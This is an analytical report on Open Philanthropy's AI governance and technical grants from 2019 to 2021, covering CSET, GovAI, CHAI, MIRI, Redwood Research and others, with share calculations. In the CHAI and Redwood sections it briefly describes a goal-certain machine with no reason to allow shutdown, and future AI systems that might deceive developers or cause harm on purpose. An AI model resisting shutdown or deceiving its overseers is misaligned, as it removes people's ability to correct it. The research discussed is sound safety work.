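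It is harder to say how much of this work concerned catastrophic risk, because nobody seems to have published a count of CSET's reports by the kind of risk they addressed. CSET described the reports' subject as the connection between emerging technology and national or international security, and its announcement did not mention catastrophic risks or transformative AI. Murdick praised the funding for letting researchers pursue the topics they thought most important, without short-term deliverables for each project. CSET's experts thus set the research agenda, and many came from intelligence, defence and cybersecurity, where catastrophic risk from AI was not the usual concern.

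The share spent on research about AI catastrophes may therefore have been small, and Open Philanthropy did not require it to be large. Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2020 post on governance that much of the work it funded would address immediate, tractable issues, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome of transformative AI. A CSET report on the Chinese computer chip industry could meet that standard without mentioning a catastrophe. The $101.92 million is a good measure of what the funder was willing to spend on advice about AI and security, but it is far more than the funder spent on research about AI catastrophes.

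### GovAI

GovAI was closer to the funder's central concerns and received far less. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* dates its first grant of the period, $450,000 for general support, to May 2020. Open Philanthropy based the amount on the combined judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which had reviewed the proposal, so the published description gives little idea of why it chose that sum.

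The second grant gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. The description of a later Open Philanthropy grant dates the second grant to December 2021. GovAI left the University of Oxford that year and became an independent organisation. The grant records reflect this move only indirectly. Muehlhauser had listed the 2020 grant under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy paid the December 2021 grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and later made a grant to GovAI without naming an intermediary. The second grant probably helped GovAI establish itself outside the university, although Open Philanthropy gave only research and training as its purpose.

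The two grants total $2,987,600. This agrees with the EA Forum article *Centre for the Governance of AI*, which puts Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI at nearly $3 million as of July 2022. The article also lists over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks.

CSET's three AI grants were worth about 34 times GovAI's two, but CSET's money had to last much longer, so the difference in what they could spend each year was smaller. Spread over the six or seven years from 2019 to 2025, CSET's AI grants come to between $14.6 million and $17 million a year. That is somewhere between 11 and 14 times the roughly $1.27 million a year from GovAI's second grant. GovAI's total leaves out grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which may have benefited GovAI while it was part of that institute.

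Another possible addition is $180,000 that Good Ventures lists for the governance researcher Jade Leung in February 2020, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The tally leaves it out because it appears under "Longtermism", not AI. Adding all of it to GovAI's total would lower the ratio only from 34 to 32.

The gap is large on any of these calculations, and it matters because the two organisations did different work. Muehlhauser gave GovAI as an example of research into how AI may develop and which nearer-term goals would improve the outcome of transformative AI. He listed CSET among his examples of training and advice for governments. Open Philanthropy therefore spent much more on advising governments than on working out what to advise. Muehlhauser also wrote that the funder was often unsure whether achieving a particular goal, such as tighter regulation, would make things better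 or worse. Staffing may explain part of the gap, since a centre with more than 50 staff needs a far bigger budget than a small research group.

### The smaller grants

The remaining governance grants in the tally total about $4.9 million. Muehlhauser investigated most of the larger ones, as he had CSET's, so this part of the programme depended unusually heavily on his judgement and contacts.

| Recipients | Amount | Purpose | Stated term |
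|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center | $1,156,194 | AI policy seminars and a pilot training programme | Two years for the first of three grants |
| Rethink Priorities | $612,185 | Research on AI governance | None |
| Individual scholars | $593,540 | Study and training for careers in AI policy | None |
| MIT (Neil Thompson) | $550,688 | Research on trends in AI and computing | None |
| WestExec | $540,000 | Report on how the Defense Department tests deep learning systems | None |
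| BERI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $325,000 | AI standards | None |
| Hypermind | $268,304 | AI forecasts and a forecasting tournament | None |
| Georgetown University | $246,564 | Fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy | None |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $242,281 | Work on AI and security, including a group on military AI | 18 months for the group on military AI |
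| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel | $210,307 | Planning projects on AI accidents and technology competition | None |
| Stanford University | $78,000 | AI Index | None |
| World Economic Forum | Up to $50,000 | AI policy workshop | One workshop |
| RAND and Andrew Lohn | $45,751 | Research on assurance and robustness | None |

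The Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington, received the most governance money. Open Philanthropy had supported its AI policy seminars since 2018, and in February 2020 it continued that support with $368,440 over two years. Four months later, it recommended another $496,540 for more seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy describe the purpose of the seminars differently. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* gives the aim as to "raise the salience of AI policy" among policymakers in Washington and to find influential thinkers. Open Philanthropy's version says that the seminars can help "inform" discussion and decisions, and its description of the June grant repeats that wording. Good Ventures often keeps older text, so Open Philanthropy probably revised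 its description. Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET might bring premature regulation by drawing more attention to AI, and raising the salience of AI is a similar aim. It may have changed the wording to avoid suggesting that it wanted such attention, but the change could also have been ordinary editing.

In April 2021 the Wilson Center received $291,214 to try out a training programme in AI policy. Good Ventures gives no details of the students. Its description of the next grant, *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, says the programme was for congressional staff and other policymakers, and ultimately aimed to give policymakers more access to technical expertise in AI. Open Philanthropy awarded that grant, worth $2,011,251 over two years, in January 2022, so it falls just outside the tally.

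Two awards supported people earlier in their careers. Open Philanthropy lists $593,540 in March 2020 for flexible scholarships, open to applications, for people who wanted to study for or explore careers in AI policy. The second, smaller award came at the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* describes it as support for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. It went to the same university as CSET's funding but was a separate award, so it isn't part of CSET's total.

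Open Philanthropy funded research by Neil Thompson at MIT that had less to do with policymaking. His projects examined how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing power machine learning methods use to reach a given level of performance, and what deep learning projects cost. The answers help people judge how fast AI may advance and who will be able to afford it.

Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists Thompson's grant as $275,344 in November 2020. Open Philanthropy updated its figure in October 2021 and now lists exactly double, $550,688. The tally counts the full amount in 2020, although Open Philanthropy probably decided on half of it a year later.

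Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also studied animal welfare, worked under a contract instead of a grant. Open Philanthropy said the research might help inform its strategy for AI policy grants. It later dated the contract to July 2021 and reported a further $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research.

Open Philanthropy seems to have used several of these small awards as trials. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* dates Thompson's next grant to March 2022. It was worth $13,277,348 over four years and allowed him to hire staff and expand his lab. It was larger than all the 2019 to 2021 governance awards outside CSET combined. If Open Philanthropy had approved it three months earlier, governance without CSET would look like a much bigger part of the programme.

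Two organisations received grants for work on AI standards, both in July 2021. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity received $25,000 for its AI Security Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards*. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $300,000 to support the development and implementation of AI safety standards.

The tally counts BERI's general support as technical, but counting it as governance would be just as reasonable. BERI's standards grant was larger than its grants for the Minecraft contest and SERI MATS combined, which weakens the case for treating the general support as technical.

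### Security institutions

Much of the remaining money went to organisations that already advised the American government on defence. The largest of these awards was a $540,000 contract with WestExec, which Open Philanthropy dates to February 2020 and says covered both producing and distributing the report. The intended readers worked in or around the Defense Department.

The three awards to CNAS, a Washington think tank, were much smaller. In October 2020 CNAS received $116,744 for Paul Scharre's projects, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* describes only as "related to AI and security". Open Philanthropy also gave it a $24,350 planning grant, which paid staff to explore possible AI governance projects.

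Open Philanthropy recommended a third award of $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. The group would look for "confidence-building measures" for military AI. Such measures, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, are meant to keep states from misunderstanding each other and stumbling into conflict. Good Ventures dates the grant to September 2021.

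Three more awards funded early work on how competition between countries or companies affects the risk of AI accidents. CSIS, another Washington think tank, received $118,307 in September 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. Open Philanthropy gave CISAC $67,000. A consulting firm whose partners included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice received a $25,000 contract, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*.

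In all three cases, the money was only for exploring possible projects. Open Philanthropy was evidently looking for other established institutions that could work on AI governance. None of the three had received a larger AI governance grant in the tally by the end of 2021, while CSET received another $46.92 million that year.

Two of the smallest awards supported work by Andrew Lohn on assurance, the evidence that a system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy gave $15,000 for his paper on robustness, and it gave the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, $30,751 for him to explore the state of assurance methods for AI.

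Open Philanthropy granted the World Economic Forum up to $50,000 for a workshop, and Daniel Dewey investigated the grant. The Forum's Global AI Council planned the workshop with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the technical research centre at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy, participants were to develop policy recommendations that could lead to future economic prosperity. The workshop had little connection with defence. The grant counts as governance because the workshop's purpose was to develop policy, even though a technical centre helped plan it.

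## Where the technical money went

CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, received about $13.1 million, more than any other technical group. MIRI received $10.4 million and Redwood Research $9.4 million. Together, the three received about 63% of the $52 million in technical grants. No single recipient dominated technical funding as CSET dominated governance funding. Most of the rest went to universities to fund particular professors' research or doctoral students.

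| Recipient | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, directly and through BERI | $1,155,000 | – | $11,955,246 | Two years for most of the 2019 money, five years for 2021 |
| MIRI | $2,652,500 | $7,703,750 | – | Two years each |
| Redwood Research | – | – | $9,420,000 | None |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $2,325,000 | $2,300,000 | $1,000,000 | Five years per class |
| Robustness research (about a dozen grants) | – | – | About $5,300,000 | Three years |
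| Ought | $1,000,000 | $1,593,333 | – | Two years for 2019, none for 2020 |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | – | – | $1,500,000 | Three years |
| UC Berkeley (Jacob Steinhardt) | $1,111,000 | – | – | Three years |
| University of Toronto (Chris Maddison) | – | $520,000 | – | Four years |
| Language-model misalignment (Ethan Perez) | – | – | $425,800 | None |
| SERI MATS | – | – | $195,000 | None |
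| Minecraft contest (BERI) | – | – | $70,000 | None |
| Total | About $8.2 million | About $12.1 million | About $29.9 million | |

The table omits a few small grants, including $150,000 in general support for BERI. Open Philanthropy hoped the money would help BERI set up new collaborations.

### CHAI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, led CHAI from its launch in 2016. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with $5,555,550 over five years and explained that grant more fully than any later one. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would draw in new researchers and make AI safety an accepted part of machine learning. Its own study suggested that philanthropists had very often built new fields by funding new academic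 centres.

These reasons have more to do with building a field than with any one theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy was also far from certain that CHAI would succeed. It forecast only a 50% chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

CHAI developed its own theory, centered on the "assistance game". In this mathematical model, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, so it has to learn about them from what the person does. CHAI (2020) reported a proof that a machine that solves such a game lets people switch it off.

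Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10 points. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2 points. If it waits, and the owner knows whether the action is good, the owner will allow a good action and switch the machine off before a bad one, which raises the expected value to 6 points. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

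The paperclip machine has no reason to wait, because it is certain of its goal. The argument also weakens if the owner often makes mistakes, since the machine then learns less from the owner's decision to switch it off. By 2020, CHAI had studied several such complications, including partial obedience and people who are unsure of their own preferences or give noisy or incomplete feedback. It had also begun testing assistance games with real people. Its next step was to extend the model to many people and many machines, which, as CHAI (2022) noted, raises old questions in moral philosophy and social science about how to decide on behalf of a group.

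The 2019 grants paid for people to do this research. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. It sent more through BERI, which could hire staff to work with CHAI, including $250,000 in January 2019 for machine learning engineers (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*). Professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Later that year, Open Philanthropy added $705,000 for another year of BERI's machine learning researchers and two years of other support for CHAI.

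The 2021 grant renewed the launch grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates it to January of that year, the same month CSET received its $8 million. It was worth about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the launch grant's $1.1 million, though Open Philanthropy has since changed the amount. Open Philanthropy wanted CHAI to expand its research and train more students. Russell had estimated in 2016 that the centre could eventually spend roughly $7 million a year, so the renewal would have covered about a third of that.

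### MIRI

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, a nonprofit outside mainstream academia, even though it had long doubted the value of MIRI's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's "Agent Foundations" programme, a mathematical study of how to design highly reliable reasoning systems. As part of this programme, MIRI studied how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove.

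MIRI chose five recent papers and results for the review. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff.

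Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI $500,000, after considering roughly $1.5 million a year for two years. It thought its own assessment could be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the research. It also valued MIRI's unusually pessimistic view of the field and its early work describing the alignment problem. In 2017 an outstanding machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on probabilities for mathematical statements, and Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was still sceptical on balance, but more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

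The tally also includes two grants to MIRI. The smaller was $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including money Open Philanthropy added that November. MIRI planned to spend it on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. When Open Philanthropy made the larger grant in 2020, it wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little since its earlier write-ups. The committee that set GovAI's 2020 grant also set the amount of this one.

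Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains the procedure. The committee, made up of some of the funder's staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations, read material from each applicant, discussed it, and voted individually on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, so the size of MIRI's 2020 grant doesn't show that the members agreed on the value of its research. If half had voted for $3 million and half for $12 million, MIRI would have received $7.5 million, a sum nobody had proposed.

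Open Philanthropy had set up the committee because it found it hard to decide how much to give its larger grantees in the effective altruism community. It admitted that it was not overseeing these grantees as closely as it wanted to, and warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

MIRI's funding rose less than the two totals suggest. The 2017 grant was still running in 2019, so MIRI was already getting a little under $3 million a year from Open Philanthropy. The new grant and the rest of the 2019 money raised this to $4.38 million a year. MIRI put that at roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021, somewhat above the half Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017.

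By then MIRI had moved on from the programme that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. From 2017 it worked mainly on a new set of projects, which it mostly kept private. Nate Soares, its executive director, said he was most excited about research that sought a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly.

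MIRI also published theoretical work in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames" describes an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns how a system should reason when it may have no exactly correct hypothesis about the world. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its overall research, so outsiders had little basis for judging most of what the grant paid for.

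MIRI's grants are among the clearest examples of funding for work on misalignment, and they make up about a fifth of the technical total. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research, and its published reasons for the grants had more to do with MIRI's distinctive outlook and the small chance of a very large success than with confidence in the research. Since it gave MIRI $10 million despite those doubts, the size of a grant is a poor measure of its confidence in the work.

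### Redwood Research

Open Philanthropy published only a brief description of its four grants to Redwood and did not say what period they covered. The money was general support for a new organisation, so the work Redwood's staff were doing in 2021 is the best guide to what it paid for.

Redwood's main project began that August. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described an attempt to stop a language model from ever writing that someone got injured. The model continued short passages of fan fiction. The team didn't want the filter to make the writing worse, so it aimed for people to prefer the filtered system's continuations to the original model's about half the time.

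The team first used passages labelled by contractors to train a classifier, a second model that estimated how likely a continuation was to involve an injury. The original model could then write continuations until the classifier rated one as safe. This was slow, so the team planned next to train a single model to write safe continuations directly, with the classifier's ratings as its reward.

By 20 September the team was still on the first step, and its best classifier made obvious mistakes. It accepted a passage in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and fires, with the expected effect. The team had so far relied mostly on standard training methods.

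Shlegeris chose the fan fiction task because he expected developers of much more powerful systems to face a similar problem. They might want a system never to deceive them, for instance, and have a reliable but slow way of checking, such as asking a person to think carefully about each output. They would then need a fast automatic check that never let a dangerous output through, even if it rejected some harmless ones. Shlegeris acknowledged that the future problem would involve difficulties absent from the fiction project, but thought the techniques might be early steps towards a solution.

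The project's close tie to misalignment shows in what the team counted as a failure. The team did not count it as a failure when the classifier missed an injury that the writing model had not understood either, partly because it was mainly concerned with AI systems that do harm intentionally, and a system can't intend a harm it doesn't recognise. Shlegeris was unsure about this rule, because a cautious system should perhaps reject anything it does not understand.

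The project led to the paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The team trained the injury filter on inputs that had made it fail. This made the filter more robust to the kinds of attack the team tried, but it is far from a guarantee that a system will never fail.

Open Philanthropy soon followed its 2021 grants to Redwood with $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year. At that rate, the earlier $9.42 million would have lasted about 16 months, though Redwood, as a new organisation, probably spent more slowly at first.

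### The fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported individual doctoral students for up to five years. Its three classes in the tally cost about $5.6 million. Competition for places grew each year. In 2019, Open Philanthropy chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. It chose ten from more than 380 in 2020, and at most five from 397 in 2021, little more than 1%.

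Open Philanthropy chose its AI fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research, but it did not require a project on alignment. It wanted to form a community as well as pay for research, and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the call for the next class, offered a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition, and invited students who already had funding to apply if the community appealed to them.

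Relatively few fellows worked directly on alignment when they joined. Of the 23 whom Open Philanthropy profiled, five mentioned human values or preferences when describing their research. In the 2019 class, for example, Smitha Milli studied how a machine can learn what people want when they behave irrationally. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, was designing tasks to measure how well a model's behaviour matched human values. Another eight mentioned making models more reliable, more robust or easier to interpret.

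Some of the other topics had little to do with safety. Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the numbers a network learns, and Cody Coleman wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. Such research could speed up AI progress, which might leave less time to solve alignment. So only part of the fellowship's $5.6 million paid for research on misalignment.

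However, a fellow's first topic did not reliably predict their later work. Ethan Perez joined in 2020 to study how machine learning systems could answer questions that people cannot. In October 2021 he was leading a $425,800 project on misalignment in language models and planned to hire four engineers, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment*. Chris Maddison, a former fellow who had become a professor in Toronto, received $520,000 in December 2020. Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research* says the grant was for research on understanding, predicting and controlling machine learning systems, and should allow three students and a postdoc to work with him.

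### University research groups

Open Philanthropy also paid established professors to take on students. In 2017 it had given Percy Liang's group at Stanford $1,337,600 over four years. It said grants of this type aimed to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a field. When it gave Liang another $1.5 million over three years in 2021, it mentioned only the first two aims. Liang's yearly funding rose from about $334,000 to $500,000.

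Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley received $1,111,000 over three years, in a grant that Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates to December 2019. Open Philanthropy expected Steinhardt to fund students working on robustness, how machines can learn values, and how to combine different people's preferences. Unlike most of the professors, Steinhardt was someone Open Philanthropy already knew well, as one of the four technical advisers in its 2016 review of MIRI. He also helped supervise three of the fellows in the 2020 and 2021 classes.

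The robustness grants of 2021 brought in far more academics. Open Philanthropy made about a dozen of these grants, worth some $5.3 million in total. Ten of them, each lasting three years, account for nearly $5 million.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
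| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
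| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Aditi Raghunathan also received support in August 2021, according to Open Philanthropy. Most of the 2021 projects dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. According to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, Jia's project also covers a related problem, how well a model copes with data unlike its training data. A model may encounter such data in ordinary use, without anyone trying to fool it.

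Open Philanthropy justified each of the ten robustness grants with nearly the same phrase about improving AI safety. That and their shared three-year term suggest that it planned them as a group. At least six supported early-career researchers. Most paid around $100,000 a year. Liang's 2017 grant had paid $320,000 to $350,000 a year for his own research and three students, so a typical robustness grant might have covered one student. Such a grant also connected Open Philanthropy with a laboratory that already did this kind of research, for a small fraction of the cost of a new centre like CHAI.

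### Ought and SERI MATS

Ought, a nonprofit founded by the former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied how machine learning could help people think. Its research concerned "factored cognition", in which people or machines answer a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones that they can handle separately. If this worked, people might be able to supervise an AI system on a task too hard to judge as a whole, because they could check the parts. But some questions may not break up neatly.

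Open Philanthropy gave Ought $1 million over two years in November 2019 because it considered Ought's research relevant to alignment. In 2020 it added $1,593,333, an amount set by the same committee that had decided MIRI's grant. According to Open Philanthropy, its technical adviser Paul Christiano had also given money to Ought when the organisation was new. Christiano had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, when he tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, and he later suggested the idea behind Redwood's fiction project.

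BERI ran SERI MATS with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and students in the program spent two months researching alignment problems under a mentor. Open Philanthropy supported the program in late 2021 with three grants totaling less than the average cost per fellow in the 2020 class.

### How the recipients changed

MIRI was the largest technical recipient in 2019, just ahead of the fellowship, and received almost two-thirds of the technical money in 2020. The tally lists no new grants to MIRI or Ought in 2021, when CHAI and Redwood together received more than 70% of a much larger total. Most of the professors in the robustness round were also new to the list.

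The approach to research changed along with the recipients. In its main 2020 project, MIRI tried to avoid relying on the usual methods of training neural networks. Redwood, Perez and the robustness researchers studied models trained by those methods. This change in technical strategy doesn't imply less interest in misalignment, which Redwood and Perez both gave as the subject of their work.

Award dates make the change look more abrupt than it was. MIRI's two-year grant from 2020 was still paying for research in 2021, and CHAI had been working under its launch grant since 2016. Open Philanthropy's review of 2020 mentioned continued support for CHAI and several robustness grants, which suggests that staff had settled some of the 2021 awards before the year began. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, named Redwood as a major alignment grant and did not mention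 CHAI.

The people choosing the grants also changed, which may explain some of the difference between 2019 and 2021. Dewey investigated most of the 2019 technical grants outside MIRI, including those to CHAI, Ought and Steinhardt. Nick Beckstead handled CHAI's renewal and the Redwood grants, and Catherine Olsson investigated many of the robustness awards. Dewey later left his programme officer post to work on alignment himself, and Open Philanthropy had begun to fund that work by May 2021.

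Open Philanthropy also invited applications for alignment projects on deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million for each. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* set a January 2022 deadline, so most of the resulting awards probably fall outside the tally.

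## Calculating the shares

After a check against the grant pages, the grants for 2019 to 2021 total about $162 million. Governance received $110.2 million (68%) and technical work $51.5 million. Without CSET, the governance share is 14%, one percentage point higher than the provisional figure. These percentages use award-date accounting, which counts each grant in full in the year Open Philanthropy made it. This method suits a question about what Open Philanthropy decided in a given year, but it counts five years of CSET's budget in 2019.

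### Checking the tally

The largest amounts in the tally match Open Philanthropy's own records. It reports $55 million for CSET's launch, and its pages for the two later CSET grants show the same amounts as the tally. The amounts for Redwood, Liang, Steinhardt and GovAI, and for Ought's 2020 grant, match its database. Muehlhauser's ratings allow a second check of the governance grants from 2019 and 2020. He rated 15 grants from those years as more than 90% governance, and all 15 are in the tally.

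Two governance grants were missing. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* lists one of them, an award of $365,361 to CISAC, the Stanford security centre, to study hypothetical scenarios in which AI affects strategic stability. It followed the $67,000 planning grant of September 2020, so at least one of the three planning projects on AI accidents and competition led to a larger award by the end of 2021. Longterm Wiki marks the record as having failed its source check, so this amount is less certain than most. Removing the award would lower the governance share calculated without CSET by about half a percentage point.

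The other missing grant is $50,000 to AI Impacts in November 2020. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* says the group planned to work on strategic questions about AI risk.

The earlier table of recipients left out ten small technical grants worth about $1.2 million. The largest was $250,000 for machine learning research at the University of Cambridge, which Good Ventures dates to April 2021. Several of the smallest paid for events or publicity, such as the $17,000 Open Philanthropy lists for a firm called Press Shop to support *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about AI. The table did include the robustness round, as a single row of about $5.3 million. The exact total is $5.37 million, in 12 grants. Besides the researchers already listed by name and amount, the round includes $330,000 over three years for Dawn Song at Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy, and $87,829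 for Aditi Raghunathan.

Duplicate entries could cause larger errors. Good Ventures has two entries with nearly the same title for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in September 2019, for $19,500,000 and $19,862,755. They may be two versions of one grant. The AI list has no possible duplicates that large, but two entries from autumn 2021 share the title "Research Project on Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy lists $210,552 for the Université de Montréal and, a little later, $237,931 for Mila, a machine learning institute in the same city. The recipients and amounts differ, so the tally counts both. If one replaced the other, the technical total would fall by less than 0.5 percent.

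The differences between the two funders' listed amounts also have little effect on the shares. Good Ventures lists less for MIRI's 2020 grant, Redwood, and Thompson's research at MIT, and more for the 2021 fellowship. Using its amounts for all four would raise the governance share from 68% to 69% and leave the governance share without CSET at 14%.

### Shares by award date

| Year | Governance ($m) | Technical ($m) | Governance share | Governance without CSET ($m) | Share without CSET |
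|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.0 | 8.2 | 87% | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 22% | 3.5 | 22% |
| 2021 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 63% | 4.8 | 13% |
| All three | 110.2 | 51.5 | 68% | 8.3 | 14% |

Each share is governance funding divided by the sum of governance and technical funding. For 2020, that is 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 12.3), or 22%. The last column excludes CSET from both the numerator and denominator.

The governance share fell by 65 percentage points in 2020 and rose by about 40 in 2021. The timing of CSET's grants explains nearly all of both changes, since CSET received awards in 2019 and 2021 but none in 2020. A single year's share is therefore a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's priorities. In its 2020 post on governance, Open Philanthropy warned that annual spending in the area "fluctuates greatly" with staff time and available opportunities.

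Without CSET the shares vary less from year to year, but they are based on small sums. CSET was the only governance recipient in 2019, so excluding it leaves no governance funding for that year. The governance share for 2020 is as low as 22% largely because of MIRI's two-year grant, which made up 63% of that year's technical funding. If the committee that set MIRI's grant had met a year later, the 2020 governance share would have been 43%.

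### Spreading the money over time

Spread accounting divides each grant evenly over the years it was meant to cover. It answers a different question: how much of this money did each kind of work have available while the period lasted? The formula is

amount counted = (grant ÷ term in years) × years of the term between January 2019 and December 2021.

Many grants have no published term, and some have no published award month. The calculation assumes that a grant starts at the beginning of its award month, or in the middle of the year if the month is unknown, and that it lasts two years if Open Philanthropy gave no term. Two years is a common term for Open Philanthropy's general support grants. For instance, Open Philanthropy states no term for MIRI's 2020 grant, but MIRI reported a two-year term.

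CSET and CHAI, the largest recipients on each side, work out as follows.

| Grant | Amount ($m) | Term | Per year ($m) | Years inside the period | Counted ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | 55.00 | 5 years | 11.00 | 3 | 33.00 |
| CSET, January 2021 | 8.00 | 2 years (assumed) | 4.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| CSET, August 2021 | 38.92 | 3 years | 12.97 | 5/12 | 5.41 |
| **CSET total** | **101.92** | | | | **42.41** |
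| CHAI, three grants of 2019 | 1.16 | 2 years (assumed for one) | 0.58 | 2 | 1.16 |
| CHAI, January 2021 | 11.96 | 5 years | 2.39 | 1 | 2.39 |
| **CHAI total** | **13.11** | | | | **3.55** |

Under this method, 42% of CSET's money, 27% of CHAI's and 97% of MIRI's counts toward 2019 to 2021. MIRI's percentage is high because its grants were short and came early. CHAI is the largest technical recipient by award date, but MIRI is the largest under this method, with $10.0 million of the $21.6 million technical total. Redwood's amount drops to about $0.8 million because its awards came near the end of 2021.

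| Year | Governance ($m) | Technical ($m) | Governance share | Share without CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 86% | 0% |
| 2020 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 60% | 12% |
| 2021 | 22.9 | 11.8 | 66% | 17% |
| All three | 46.0 | 21.6 | 68% | 14% |

The overall shares are the same as before, partly by chance. About 42% of both the technical and the governance money falls inside the period, because MIRI's short grants offset CHAI's long one and the late awards to Redwood. The yearly shares change. The governance share no longer drops sharply in 2020, when CSET was still spending its launch grant. Without CSET, the governance share rises from 2020 to 2021, whereas it fell when grants were counted by award date. Most of the technical money awarded in 2021 was for later years, while many governance grants from 2020 were still funding work in 2021.

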